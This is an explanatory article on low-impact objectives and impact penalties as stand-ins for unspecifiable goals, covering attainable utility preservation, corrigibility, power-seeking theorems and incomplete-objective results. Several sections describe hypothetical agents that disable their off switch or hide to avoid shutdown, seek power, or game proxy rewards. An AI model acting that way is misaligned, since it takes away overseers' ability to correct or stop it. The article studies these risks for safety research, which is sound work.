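# Low-impact objectives as stand-ins for goals that cannot be specified

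## What is a low-impact objective, and what is it meant to stand in for?

A low-impact objective is a goal for an AI system that combines a task with a penalty for changing anything else. AI safety researchers proposed these objectives because designers can usually specify the task but cannot list everything the system should leave alone. The penalty is meant to cover whatever such a list would miss.

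*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a robot whose job is to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the designer rewards it only for moving the box, even a working robot will probably knock the vase over, because the straight route is quicker. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can think of every such accident in advance.

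The example shows how the *intended goal* differs from the *specified objective*. The intended goal is everything the designers want, including what they did not think to state, while the specified objective is the reward or instruction that the system actually gets. The designers want the vase intact, but the specified objective leaves this out. The broken vase is a *side effect*, a change to the world that the task did not require. Amodei and colleagues point out that leaving something out of a reward amounts to indifference about it, so an agent may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

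### States, actions and rewards

Most of the technical work on side effects uses reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns from experience to collect as much reward as it can. Barnett (2019), in *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, sets out the standard model, the Markov decision process. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, and a table gives the probability of each possible next state. The *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions.

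Several impact penalties use the *Q-value* of an action, which is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and then acts as well as possible. Suppose the robot earns 10 for delivering the box and loses 1 for every step, with no discounting. (These numbers, like all those about the vase below, are invented.) The route through the vase takes four steps and the route around it takes six. At the start, stepping towards the vase has a Q-value of 10 − 4 = 6 and stepping to the side has a Q-value of 10 − 6 = 4, so a robot that maximises this reward breaks the vase.

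### How the penalty changes the best route

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a formula that covers most of the proposals. In words, the reward is the specified reward minus λ times the distance from a baseline. In symbols, slightly simplified:

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at time *t* and $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward that the designer wrote down. The *baseline* $b_t$ is the state to which the actual state is compared. Amodei and colleagues explain that if the baseline were the starting state, the agent would resist every change, including natural ones and those that other people make. Many proposals therefore use an *inaction baseline*, the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing from the start. The *deviation measure* $d$ is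 the formula for how far the actual state is from the baseline, and researchers have proposed several. The *penalty weight* λ sets how much the *impact penalty* counts against the task.

In the room example, the inaction baseline is the room as it would be if the robot had stood still, with the box where it was and the vase intact. Here, $d$ counts the objects whose condition differs from this baseline, the penalty applies once, at the end of the job, and λ is 3.

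| What the robot does | Specified reward | Objects changed | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes through the vase | 6 | 2 (box and vase) | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Goes around the vase | 4 | 1 (box) | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Going around the vase is now best, although the designer never mentioned a vase. The same count would have protected a lamp or a laptop in the same place. But the robot is also penalized 3 for moving the box, even though that is its task. With λ below 2 it still breaks the vase, and with λ above 4 it does best by standing still.

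Penalties of this kind are still used. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes an agent whose penalty averages the drops in various Q-values that an action causes, compared with doing nothing at that step.

### The part of the reward that nobody writes

Lindner and colleagues split the full reward into a task part, which covers getting the job done, and an environment part, which covers how to behave in the surroundings whatever the job is. They describe a penalty on large changes as a coarse approximation of the environment part. A designer who builds a robot to move boxes readily thinks of what matters for moving boxes, but the environment part has to deal with everything else that could happen, and most of the mistakes and omissions end up there. Lindner and colleagues connect this with the frame problem in classical AI,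 the difficulty of stating both what an action changes and everything it leaves unchanged.

The object count from the table is a coarse stand-in for a complete environment part. Suppose the complete part would subtract 20 for a broken vase and 0.1 for a nudged chair, and would add 5 if the robot turned off a tap that somebody had left running. The object count subtracts 3 in all three cases. That is too little for the vase, though enough to change the route, and far too much for the chair. For the tap, it has the wrong sign. Amodei and colleagues concede that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding harm to others, and that a side effect everybody likes is no reason for concern.

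A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that someone pursues in place of the intended goal. According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the law to a 1975 remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary economics, which Keith Hoskin reformulated and Marilyn Strathern popularised in 1997. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a cleaning robot. A robot that cleans more ordinarily uses more bleach, so bleach consumption looks like a fair measure of cleaning. But if the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour bleach down the drain.

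The harm from optimising a proxy often appears late. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models from people's judgements, describes *over-optimisation*, in which performance on the true objective first improves and then worsens as training pushes the proxy score up. This doesn't happen with every proxy. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), pursuing high proxy scores can remain useful if very good outcomes are common enough compared with very large errors in the proxy.

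A low-impact objective contains two proxies, one for the task and one for what the designer wants for the rest of the environment. Goodhart's law still applies to both. Designers hope that "change little" is a better proxy for their wishes about the environment than leaving those wishes out of the objective, and that it remains a good proxy for longer as optimization gets stronger.

### Three jobs for one penalty

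How much pressure the penalty must withstand depends on its purpose. People have given it at least three, and a penalty that serves one may not serve the others.

The most modest use of a low-impact objective is to cover what the designer left out, such as not breaking a vase. It succeeds if it reduces accidental damage. Amodei and colleagues mainly have this use in mind. They observe that side effects are more similar across tasks than the tasks themselves are. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a penalty that works for one might also work for the other. They do not offer such a penalty as a replacement for testing, or for thinking about how a particular system might fail.

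A different hope is that low impact will limit the damage until somebody corrects the objective. The designers expect to get the goal wrong and want to survive the mistake. Armstrong (2012), in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, wrote that reduced impact "gives us time to correct errors". Alexander Turner, who developed one of the main impact penalties, explained what this requires in a comment on Barnett's post. People specify a goal, the agent pursues it, and people refine it if they dislike the result. That process can fail if the agent makes what people want infeasible or harder to achieve, or if it gains or keeps so much power that nobody can correct it. By this standard, breaking a replaceable vase may be tolerable, but disabling the off switch is not. The penalty need not be permanent. Barnett (2019), in *Four Ways An Impact Measure Could Help Alignment*, imagines an AI whose penalty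 fades as it gathers evidence about what people value, and also a penalty that applies only during testing.

The third job, making a powerful system safe under almost any goal, is far more ambitious. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from orders that sound harmless, such as "filter spam in this account" or "cure this person's cancer". A sufficiently powerful AI could carry out the first by shutting down the internet and the second by killing every cell in the patient's body. The usual remedy is to add clauses against killing people, imprisoning them, and so on, with more clauses as the AI's power grows. Armstrong and Levinstein propose to limit the AI's impact instead, and expect that people could then safely give even a very powerful system many goals that would otherwise be dangerous. For example, a system told to make paperclips would make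 a few extra and leave the rest of the world alone. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, connect this ambition with a puzzle from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. Making the strawberries is beyond current technology, so the AI must be very capable, and the low-impact problem is getting it to do nothing else.

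Showing that a penalty saves vases tells us little about whether it would prevent a catastrophe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an agent's results with two reference points: the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and the much lower value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the first without causing a catastrophe. How catastrophic an agent's performance is depends on how far it falls towards the second, by undoing what makes the present world good for people. A penalty could therefore prevent many small losses and still fail against an agent capable of causing a catastrophe.

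There is also a theoretical reason for caution. Earlier the same year, the three had proved in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes produces catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about human preferences. This does not directly rule out the third job, because the proof assumes that, once we know the true preferences, the proxy carries no further information about the agent's environment. An impact penalty that compares the world with what would have happened without the agent does depend on the environment, so the theorem does not cover it as it stands. Whether such a penalty would avoid catastrophe remains an open question.

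Barnett suspects that some critics fault impact penalties for failing at something their supporters never intended. That seems right. By the same reasoning, a penalty's success at protecting furniture is not evidence that it would contain a superintelligence.

### Where the idea came from

An early related idea comes from classical planning, the branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of steps before acting. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) describe a construction robot that fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. They also describe a software agent that is told to free up disk space and deletes irreplaceable files. They propose two kinds of rule. A "dont-disturb" rule forbids the agent to make a condition false if it was true at the start, and takes priority over direct orders. A "restore" rule requires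 the agent to put things back by the time it finishes, unless this conflicts with its orders. Both rules use the state of the world when the command arrives as the reference point, so the agent doesn't have to clean up messes that were already there. But somebody still has to list the conditions that matter, which later proposals try to avoid.

In a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, Armstrong replaced the list with a general penalty on impact. He imagined a master AI that writes the source code for a second AI and sends it down a wire, where a random event has a small chance of erasing it. The master AI can then compare its predictions for the world if the code arrives and if it does not, and subtract a penalty for the difference. Armstrong reasoned that an unrestrained superintelligence's goal is the most important fact about the future, so if an AI has low impact, knowing its goal should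 tell you little about it.

Yudkowsky immediately objected in the comments that an AI with a huge penalty to minimise would use enormous power, perhaps deploying nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel every side effect of its existence. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that if the task is worth between 0 and 1 and the AI can do nothing at no penalty, then doing nothing scores at least 0. Any plan with a penalty above 1 scores less than 0, so the AI will never choose it. The designer therefore needs a penalty that reliably exceeds 1 for massive nanotechnology and stays small for some useful plan. Yudkowsky was not persuaded, because even tiny physical disturbances grow into large ones, and Christiano doubted that a generally useful version was possible. Armstrong's follow-up, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013), mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name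 for the idea, "domesticity".

Armstrong and Levinstein turned the proposal into a paper, with the formula $U = u - \mu R$, where *u* measures success at the task, *R* is the penalty, and μ plays the same role as λ. They capped *u* but not *R*, so that no amount of success at the task could outweigh a large enough impact. Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever successfully switched the AI on. That differs slightly from a world in which the AI is on and does nothing, since its presence alone may affect what people do.

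In 2016 several researchers took up the question. In *Low impact*, Yudkowsky (2016) stated the conjecture behind the whole approach, that "have fewer side effects" might have a simple core that a system could learn with a manageable amount of training, whereas a list of bad effects has no such core. Taylor (2016) included objectives that discourage "an overly large impact" in a research proposal for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Amodei and colleagues, who credit Armstrong's post, moved the problem from superintelligence to an office robot and proposed experiments with blocks and vases that researchers could run immediately. They also changed the aim from containing a powerful system to filling the gaps in an ordinary reward. Few others published on the subject at first. Barnett's survey of the first five years covered only four papers, including Armstrong's original post. Work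 increased from about 2018, when researchers began to propose concrete deviation measures and test them in small simulated worlds.

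## Why might avoiding change serve a goal nobody can write down?

It is not obvious why an impact penalty should steer an agent towards what people want, since the penalty contains no description of it. Researchers have offered four informal arguments, which support different uses of the penalty. None is a proof, although the last relies on a theorem.

### The status quo argument

People have long arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a change nobody asked for will probably make things worse. An agent that avoids such changes will mostly be avoiding harm. Amodei and colleagues argue roughly that because the environment is already fairly good by human standards, a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the reason inaction is an appealing baseline. If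 somebody has been walking around a room and the vase in the middle is still whole, they were probably taking care not to break it.

For this argument to work, the current state of the world only has to be better than a random one. As an invented example, suppose a room holds 20 objects, each of which can be in any of ten conditions. The owner wants each object in one particular condition, and 17 of them already are. An agent now picks an object at random and changes it to a different condition, also at random. With probability 0.85 it picks an object that was right and makes it wrong. With probability 0.15 it picks one that was wrong, and it then has a one in nine chance of making it right. The expected change in the number of right objects is −0.85 + 0.15/9, or about −0.83. If only half the objects had been right, it would be about −0.44. It reaches zero when a tenth of them are right,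 which is the share expected from a random arrangement.

An agent pursuing a task does not make random changes. Marklund and colleagues illustrate the difference with two robots. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network moves at random, so it probably falls over and lies there, leaving the world about as good as it was. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward pushes the world towards an arbitrary outcome, and most arbitrary outcomes are worth almost nothing to people. The second robot is the better model of a capable agent with a badly specified objective. On this view, the case for staying near the status quo gets stronger as agents become more capable. However, Marklund and colleagues' theorem assumes, rather than proves, that the present world is worth much more than an arbitrary one.

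The main objection is that parts of the status quo are bad. People have diseases and leaking taps, and they often want an agent because something needs to change. The calculation above doesn't answer this objection, because it concerns the average unrequested change, while a penalty applies to every change, including those that people would welcome.

Shah and colleagues built a small test that shows how penalising change can interfere with what a designer wants. A toy train stops after ten time steps unless somebody gives it a new battery, and the designer wants the robot to keep the train running and also go to a purple door. They tried one penalty for any departure from the starting state and another for making states harder to reach. Both penalties applied to using up a battery. When the specified reward covered only the door, no agent kept the train running, with or without a penalty.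 When the reward covered the train as well, the agent with no penalty succeeded, while the penalised agents succeeded only if the penalty weight was small.

The train also keeps running only if somebody looks after it, which raises the question of what counts as the status quo. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) point out in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* that every baseline contains an assumption about this. Comparing the world with its starting state assumes that people have already put things where they want them. The inaction baseline assumes that people have started processes that will bring about what they want. The *stepwise inaction baseline*, which asks what would happen if the agent did nothing at the current step only, allows for people and processes that keep responding to the agent. All three assumptions are plausible for a tidy room but wrong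 for a patient with untreated cancer.

### The simplicity argument

Yudkowsky conjectures in *Low impact* that "have fewer side effects" has a simple core and a list of bad effects does not. The list has no such core because deciding which parts of the world matter takes many judgement calls about human values. This difference is a reason to teach an agent a general penalty on side effects instead of writing down what matters. The list would also omit things the agent only later becomes able to affect, whereas a general penalty would cover them by default.

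The objection is that deciding which changes count may bring back the complexity. Yudkowsky develops it with an AI ordered to paint all cars pink. People gasp when they see the pink cars, and if the paint is made of self-replicating nanomachines, the nanomachines go on to eat bystanders. Both are further effects of the finished task, but the penalty should allow the gasping and forbid the eating. The obvious difference is that people don't much mind gasping, but a rule that depends on what people mind loses the simplicity that made low impact attractive.

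Yudkowsky considers whether an impact penalty could avoid mentioning values by applying only to effects that are unusually large for the task. Most ways of painting a car lead people to notice, for example, but only a few lead to replicating machines. Yudkowsky's counterexample is an AI told to shut down a nuclear plant. People would want it to work hard to prevent any release of radioactivity, even if some release is typical. Even describing the world, which seems neutral, involves choices of this kind. Amodei and colleagues note that a spinning fan can count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on how the designer represents the state.

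This argument rests on a conjecture, and Yudkowsky concedes that nobody yet knows how to state the simple core. The argument seems to hold in a weaker form, where the core only has to be simpler than the full list of what matters. If the goal is to cure cancer, designers could exempt the few further effects that people would want to allow, such as patients feeling healthier and the population growing, and penalise everything else. Even if an impact measure is too crude to control an agent, people could use it to sort a proposed plan's effects by size and review the largest before giving permission.

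### The correction argument

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli formalize the hope that people can correct a wrong objective later. They treat specification as a repeated game in which the designers revise the reward after each round. They measure the outcome by *regret*, the total shortfall over all rounds according to the reward the designers should have written. A robot that goes to the wrong part of the factory adds to regret in one round, but one that wrecks an expensive machine also adds to it in every later round, because the machine stays broken after the designers fix the reward.

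The argument is that correcting an agent works only if it can still achieve the correct goal afterwards. Nobody knows what that goal is, but an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and breaking a widget machine interferes with making many kinds of widget. An agent that preserves its ability to achieve many goals will therefore probably preserve its ability to achieve the right one. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) applies this idea by penalizing changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, called auxiliary rewards.

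The argument depends mostly on the claim that abilities rise and fall together. Turner and colleagues supported it with experiments in small grid worlds, where five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough to produce careful behaviour. They reasoned that if abilities were unrelated, they would have needed an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". Turner later told AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, that there was no formal explanation at the time, only intuitions such as that a dead agent cannot do anything.

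People must also be able to make the correction. Suppose a robot predicts that its designers will shut it down if it does nothing. If it hides in the factory, it keeps abilities it would otherwise lose, so penalising only lost abilities would not discourage hiding. Turner and colleagues therefore penalise gains as well as losses, so escaping shutdown counts as a large impact.

The weak point is that the robot's options are not the same as people's. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, objected to Turner that a broken vase matters because its owner can no longer put it on the table, and that the robot's lost opportunities with vases seem irrelevant. Turner replied that the robot's possible actions are much easier to specify than a person's. If people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, then there is a limit to how bad things can get. This assumes that the robot's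 abilities are a fair measure of what people can get, and Turner granted that they sometimes are not. Turner also expected impact penalties to have a lot of trouble when an agent must make an irreversible choice quickly, since nobody can correct it in time.

Keeping the option of correction open is also worth little if nobody uses it. Nayebi (2025) formalizes this point in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. An agent is *corrigible* if it stays open to correction and shutdown. Nayebi gives an agent five objectives, weighted so that each always takes priority over those after it: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having low impact (a version of AUP) and doing the task. Nayebi proves that this agent's best policy in a one-round game is corrigible, but also that corrigible policies in general can have negative expected value for people.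 To rule this out for the five-part design, Nayebi assumes that shutting down at once is not harmful on average, and that a vigilant overseer switches the agent off whenever letting it act looks worse than stopping it. Nayebi protects the off switch with its own objective, ranked above low impact, rather than relying on a general impact penalty.

### The power argument

The remaining argument, which is the most ambitious, would if sound support the hope that a penalty could make a powerful system safe under almost any goal. It begins with Turner's post *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, which proposes that "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives."

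A catastrophe here is an event that destroys someone's ability to get what they want. Some events are catastrophes only for agents with peculiar values. If an agent cares only about universes in which nobody has ever tied a shoe, one tied shoe is a catastrophe for it. An asteroid strike, by contrast, ruins the prospects of almost every goal. Turner thinks that most human catastrophes are like the asteroid strike. Given energy, time and competence, people can make something good out of most situations, so they most need to keep control over the future.

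Control is also useful to an agent with almost any goal, and it is limited. Turner imagines two agents with identical reward functions, each wanting as much power as possible for itself. They still fight, because they can't both be in control. If an agent is penalized for gaining power, it has less reason to take control away from people. People can then keep pursuing their values without anyone having to tell the agent what those values are.

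These steps have very different standing.

| Step | Standing |
|---|---|
| Optimal policies tend to seek power | Theorem, for environments with certain symmetries |
| Capable AI systems will act much like optimal policies | Assumption |
| An agent that gains power in a shared world takes it from people | Informal argument |
| People who keep control of the future can still get most of what they value | Informal argument |
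| Catastrophes from unaligned goals come mainly from seeking power | Conjecture |
| A penalty on gaining power would prevent those catastrophes | Follows only if the other steps hold and the penalty really measures power |

The theorem comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). For example, suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leaves it in one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states, and in 18 of them the highest reward is in one of the three states that require staying on. The best policy for three quarters of these goals is therefore to stay on. This is because the agent can reach more final states by staying on, not because of anything in the goals themselves.

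The theorem falls far short of establishing the conjecture. It is about exactly optimal policies, which trained systems rarely have, and its model contains nobody from whom the agent could take power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad raises five challenges to theorems of this kind and argues that they apply to this one. By the time of the AXRP interview, Turner had become less excited about using impact penalties to contain very powerful systems, partly because competing firms would be tempted to allow their systems a little more impact each time. Turner had also come to doubt that maximising an objective is a good way to think about the AI systems people want.

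Even if the conjecture is true, restraining an AI's power does not prevent other harms. Turner mentions an AI that mismanages a power grid and triggers a nuclear war without seeking political power. Breaking an heirloom is a much smaller harm that barely reduces its owner's control over the future, yet most impact penalties are meant to prevent this sort of damage. One reader of Turner's post objected that the definition of catastrophe ignores degree. The reader argued that an asteroid strike would be terrible but would also end all torture, so much worse outcomes are possible. Turner answered that a useful concept of catastrophe need not pick out the worst outcome. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it means that restraining power at best protects people's ability to pursue their values, without limiting how much they suffer along the way.

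### Can designers specify low impact locally?

All four arguments are appealing partly because a designer can write the penalty without describing the intended goal. But the designer can only partly specify low impact from the agent and its immediate surroundings alone.

The penalty is easy to write. For AUP, the designer needs little more than an action that counts as doing nothing, a penalty weight, and a set of auxiliary rewards, which a computer can generate at random.

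Computing the penalty is much harder, because impact is a difference between two futures and the agent has to predict both, including effects far from where it acts. When somebody twitches a thumb, gravity very slightly disturbs atoms on the other side of the galaxy. If the penalty counts how many things an action affects, an agent with an accurate model of physics will find that every action gets the same enormous count. Subtracting the same number from every option doesn't change which one is best, so the agent acts as if it had no penalty. Yudkowsky worries that an agent might be careful throughout its training, when its model contains only a few causal links, and stop being careful once it understands the world better.

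Measuring the agent's abilities instead of physical change helps, because moving an atom that the agent can never reach again hardly affects what it can achieve. But abilities must also be predicted. The original AUP measures them with Q-values, which are predictions, and according to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), one of its main limitations is that it requires the optimal Q-values for every auxiliary reward.

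Turner and colleagues found a case where looking only one step ahead can greatly understate an action's impact. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two time steps. Its only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step that it stays on, so with their usual discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. Disabling the switch now has a Q-value of 250. Waiting one step has a Q-value of 249, because it is calculated as if the agent will then do what is best for staying on and disable the switch at the second step. The penalty for disabling the switch is the difference between the two, which is 1, whereas the impact compared with being shut down is 250.

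They fixed this by giving the agent a model of its world. The agent used the model to compare what would happen if it acted and then did nothing for several steps with what would happen if it did nothing throughout. In their experiments, an agent with a perfect model and a nine-step horizon left the switch alone. An agent that used the one-step penalty disabled the switch unless the penalty weight was above 1, and at that weight agents never reached the goal in any of the test worlds. Both agents used the same learned values for the auxiliary rewards, so the difference came from the ability to look ahead. A perfect model was available only because the worlds were tiny grids.

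With an impact penalty, the designer no longer has to specify everything that matters, but the agent has to predict what its actions will cause. This is often an improvement, because more capable agents tend to have better models, and people can check a prediction against what happens but have no similar test of whether a list of values is complete. The penalty helps least when the agent has the same blind spots as its designer. For example, a cleaning robot that has never learned that water damages electronics will compute almost no penalty for spilling a bucket of water in a server room.

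## When does holding everything else fixed protect an incomplete goal?

The arguments so far are informal, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) treats part of the question mathematically. It models an agent whose objective leaves out some of what people value, and proves when the omission is harmful and when it isn't. One of its remedies is a very simple form of low impact, which requires the agent to leave everything the objective omits exactly as it was.

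### Attributes and a budget

The model describes the world with *L* numbers, called attributes. People's utility *U*, which represents the intended goal, rises with each attribute, other things equal. Raising any attribute uses some of a limited resource budget, so people cannot have everything at once. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

People cannot change this world themselves, so they must act through an agent. The objective they give it includes only *J* of the *L* attributes, with *J* smaller than *L*. The objective rises with each included attribute and does not depend on the rest. The agent moves through feasible states until its objective is as high as it can get. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing about the route it takes. They also assume that nothing changes unless the agent changes it, so the starting state and the inaction baseline are the same.

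Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Revenue is easy to measure, while well-being is extremely hard to measure. Utility is A + B + C + D, and the squares of the four may sum to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. They tried every objective that includes two of the four attributes, and in each case utility eventually fell below its starting level.

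The numbers in the next table are invented for this setting. No attribute can fall below 0. The system starts at (2, 4, 6, 6), where the squares sum to 92, so a little of the budget is unused.

| What the agent does | A | B | C | D | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the start) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Maximises A alone | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Maximises A, with B, C and D fixed | 3.46 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 19.46 |
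| Maximises A, with only B and C fixed | 6.93 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 16.93 |
| Maximises the full utility | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

### What happens to the attributes nobody mentions

An agent that maximises revenue alone drives every other attribute to its floor. By Theorem 1, the same happens to any attribute missing from an agent's objective, if the agent settles on a final state. Suppose well-being were still at 1 in the final state. The agent could lower it slightly and spend the freed budget on revenue. This would raise its objective, so the state would not be final. Adding more attributes to the objective does not protect those still left out. An agent that maximises A + B + C raises each to 5.77 but leaves D at 0, for a utility of 17.32.

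Theorem 1 does not by itself show that the outcome is bad, since the unmentioned attributes might matter little. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. For every level of utility *u*, the set of states that are within the budget and have utility of at least *u*, ignoring the floors, must be *compact*. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction either exceeds the budget or brings utility below *u*. If the condition holds, then for every incomplete objective and every level of utility, however low, some floor for an unmentioned attribute is low enough for the agent to end at or below that level. The converse also holds. The condition is met, for example, when further increases in an attribute bring less and less utility for the budget they use.

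Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) gives a smaller example that shows why the floor matters. Utility is *x* + *y*, and the two attributes are limited by $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. If the floor is 0, an agent that maximises *x* ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at 0. If the floor is −10, the agent raises *x* only to about 4.32 but lowers *y* to −10, and utility falls to about −5.7. The agent gives up ten units of *y* for less than a tenth of a unit of *x* because its objective doesn't include *y*.

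Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent is completely indifferent to what its objective omits. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, study a milder case, adapted from an economic theory of employees who neglect the tasks their employer cannot measure. Their agent divides a limited amount of effort and responds partly to its evaluation and partly to the true goal. They prove that it still gives too little effort to whatever the evaluation misses, though it can still give it some. The recommender fits their model if each attribute equals the square root of the effort spent on it. An agent that responds half to revenue and half to the full utility then ends at about (7.56, 3.78, 3.78, 3.78), with a utility of 18.90, which is higher than at the start. If it responds nine tenths to revenue and one tenth to the full utility, its utility ends at 12.81.

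### Holding the rest fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to require that every unmentioned attribute keep its starting value. The designer also builds the objective in a particular way, by taking *U* and filling in the starting values of the unmentioned attributes:

$$\tilde{U}(s_{\text{mentioned}}) = U(s_{\text{mentioned}},\, s^{(0)}_{\text{unmentioned}})$$

By Proposition 2, the objective then equals true utility in every state the agent is allowed to reach, so every gain on the objective is a gain in true utility. The proof is by substitution, since the two sides of the formula are equal when the unmentioned attributes have their starting values.

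In the recommender, revenue can rise to 3.46 and utility to 19.46, which is most of the way to the best possible result, even though the objective includes only one of the four attributes. But the whole gain comes from the unused part of the budget. If the starting state had used all 100 units, an agent told to raise revenue and change nothing else could not have raised revenue at all.

The protection is also fragile, because forgetting even one of the three unmentioned attributes can make the outcome worse than if nobody had switched the agent on. Suppose the designer fixes B and C but forgets D. The agent can then take resources only from D, and it ends at a utility of 16.93. That is better than the 10 it reaches with no protection, but still a loss compared with leaving it off. Forgetting B instead gives 17.29, which is also a loss.

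Proposition 2 also depends on the objective weighing the mentioned attributes correctly against each other. Suppose the objective mentions A and B, and the designer successfully fixes C and D but counts A ten times as heavily as B. The agent ends at a utility of 17.79, again below the start. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result about objectives that rise with every attribute people value but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. Its example is a restaurant agent whose objective rewards both the number of meals served and the customers' satisfaction. Under some such objectives, the agent sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

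The general result covers any state in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another, such as (10, 0, 0, 0) in the recommender. However little people like such a state, there is an objective that mentions every attribute and still drives the world there. Holding unmentioned attributes fixed cannot help, because there are none. The theorem shows only that such objectives exist, and Cross and colleagues say they have no estimate of how often training would produce one.

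El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, offer a rival account of proxy failure in which missing attributes play no special part. They treat a proxy as the true goal plus an error, and ask what happens as someone selects options with higher and higher proxy scores. If the goal and the error both follow a bell curve, the proxy loses its value extremely slowly. If the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, huge errors are still rare but much more common than under a bell curve, and options with high scores are increasingly those with huge errors. The average value of the goal then first rises and later falls back to what a random choice would give.

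They also simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever the system has shown. The proxy was correct about the user's original taste but used too low a rate for how quickly that taste would shift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8, which many designers would find reassuring. Yet the version with the highest proxy score scored only 986 on the true goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version. This proxy left out no attribute and had only one number wrong, so a rule about unmentioned attributes would not obviously have applied. A penalty for changing users' tastes might have helped, but only if somebody had realized that the system could change them.

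### How good does the starting point have to be?

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for determining when an incomplete objective does harm. The condition is too weak because it can hold when no harm occurs. In the two-attribute example with a floor of 0, suppose the world starts at (2, 2), with utility 4. Compactness holds, but the agent that maximises *x* ends with utility 4.25, a small improvement. Theorem 2 guarantees harm only if the floor is low enough, and a floor of 0 is too high in this case.

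Compactness is also too strong, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth takes the same example and maps utility into the range from 0 to 1 without changing how the states rank. The agent behaves exactly as before and ends in the same corner, far from the best state. But compactness no longer holds, because every feasible state now has utility above 0, and the feasible states extend without limit once the floors are ignored. This makes compactness hard to accept as the explanation of the harm, since it depends on which numbers are used to represent the same ranking.

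Neth proposes two replacements. One, *Minimal Balance*, holds if at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor in every best feasible state. By Theorem 1, all the unmentioned attributes end at their floors, so under Minimal Balance the agent cannot end in a best state. It may still end in a better state than it started in, as it does from (2, 2).

*Actual Balance* is stronger. It holds when some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. An agent that settles on a final state must then leave people worse off than if it had done nothing. This closely resembles the status quo argument, but it assumes something more specific than a generally good world. It also assumes less about people's values than compactness does, since people only have to rank states, not assign them numbers.

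The recommender satisfies Actual Balance. Its starting utility is 18, and the highest possible utility with any one attribute at 0 is 17.32, so every incomplete objective ends in a loss. If the system had started at (2, 2, 2, 2), with a utility of 8, maximising revenue alone would have raised utility to 10. Protecting the unmentioned attributes therefore matters most when people already have a good deal to lose. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first two theorems, Neth's results describe where optimisation ends but not how soon the harm begins.

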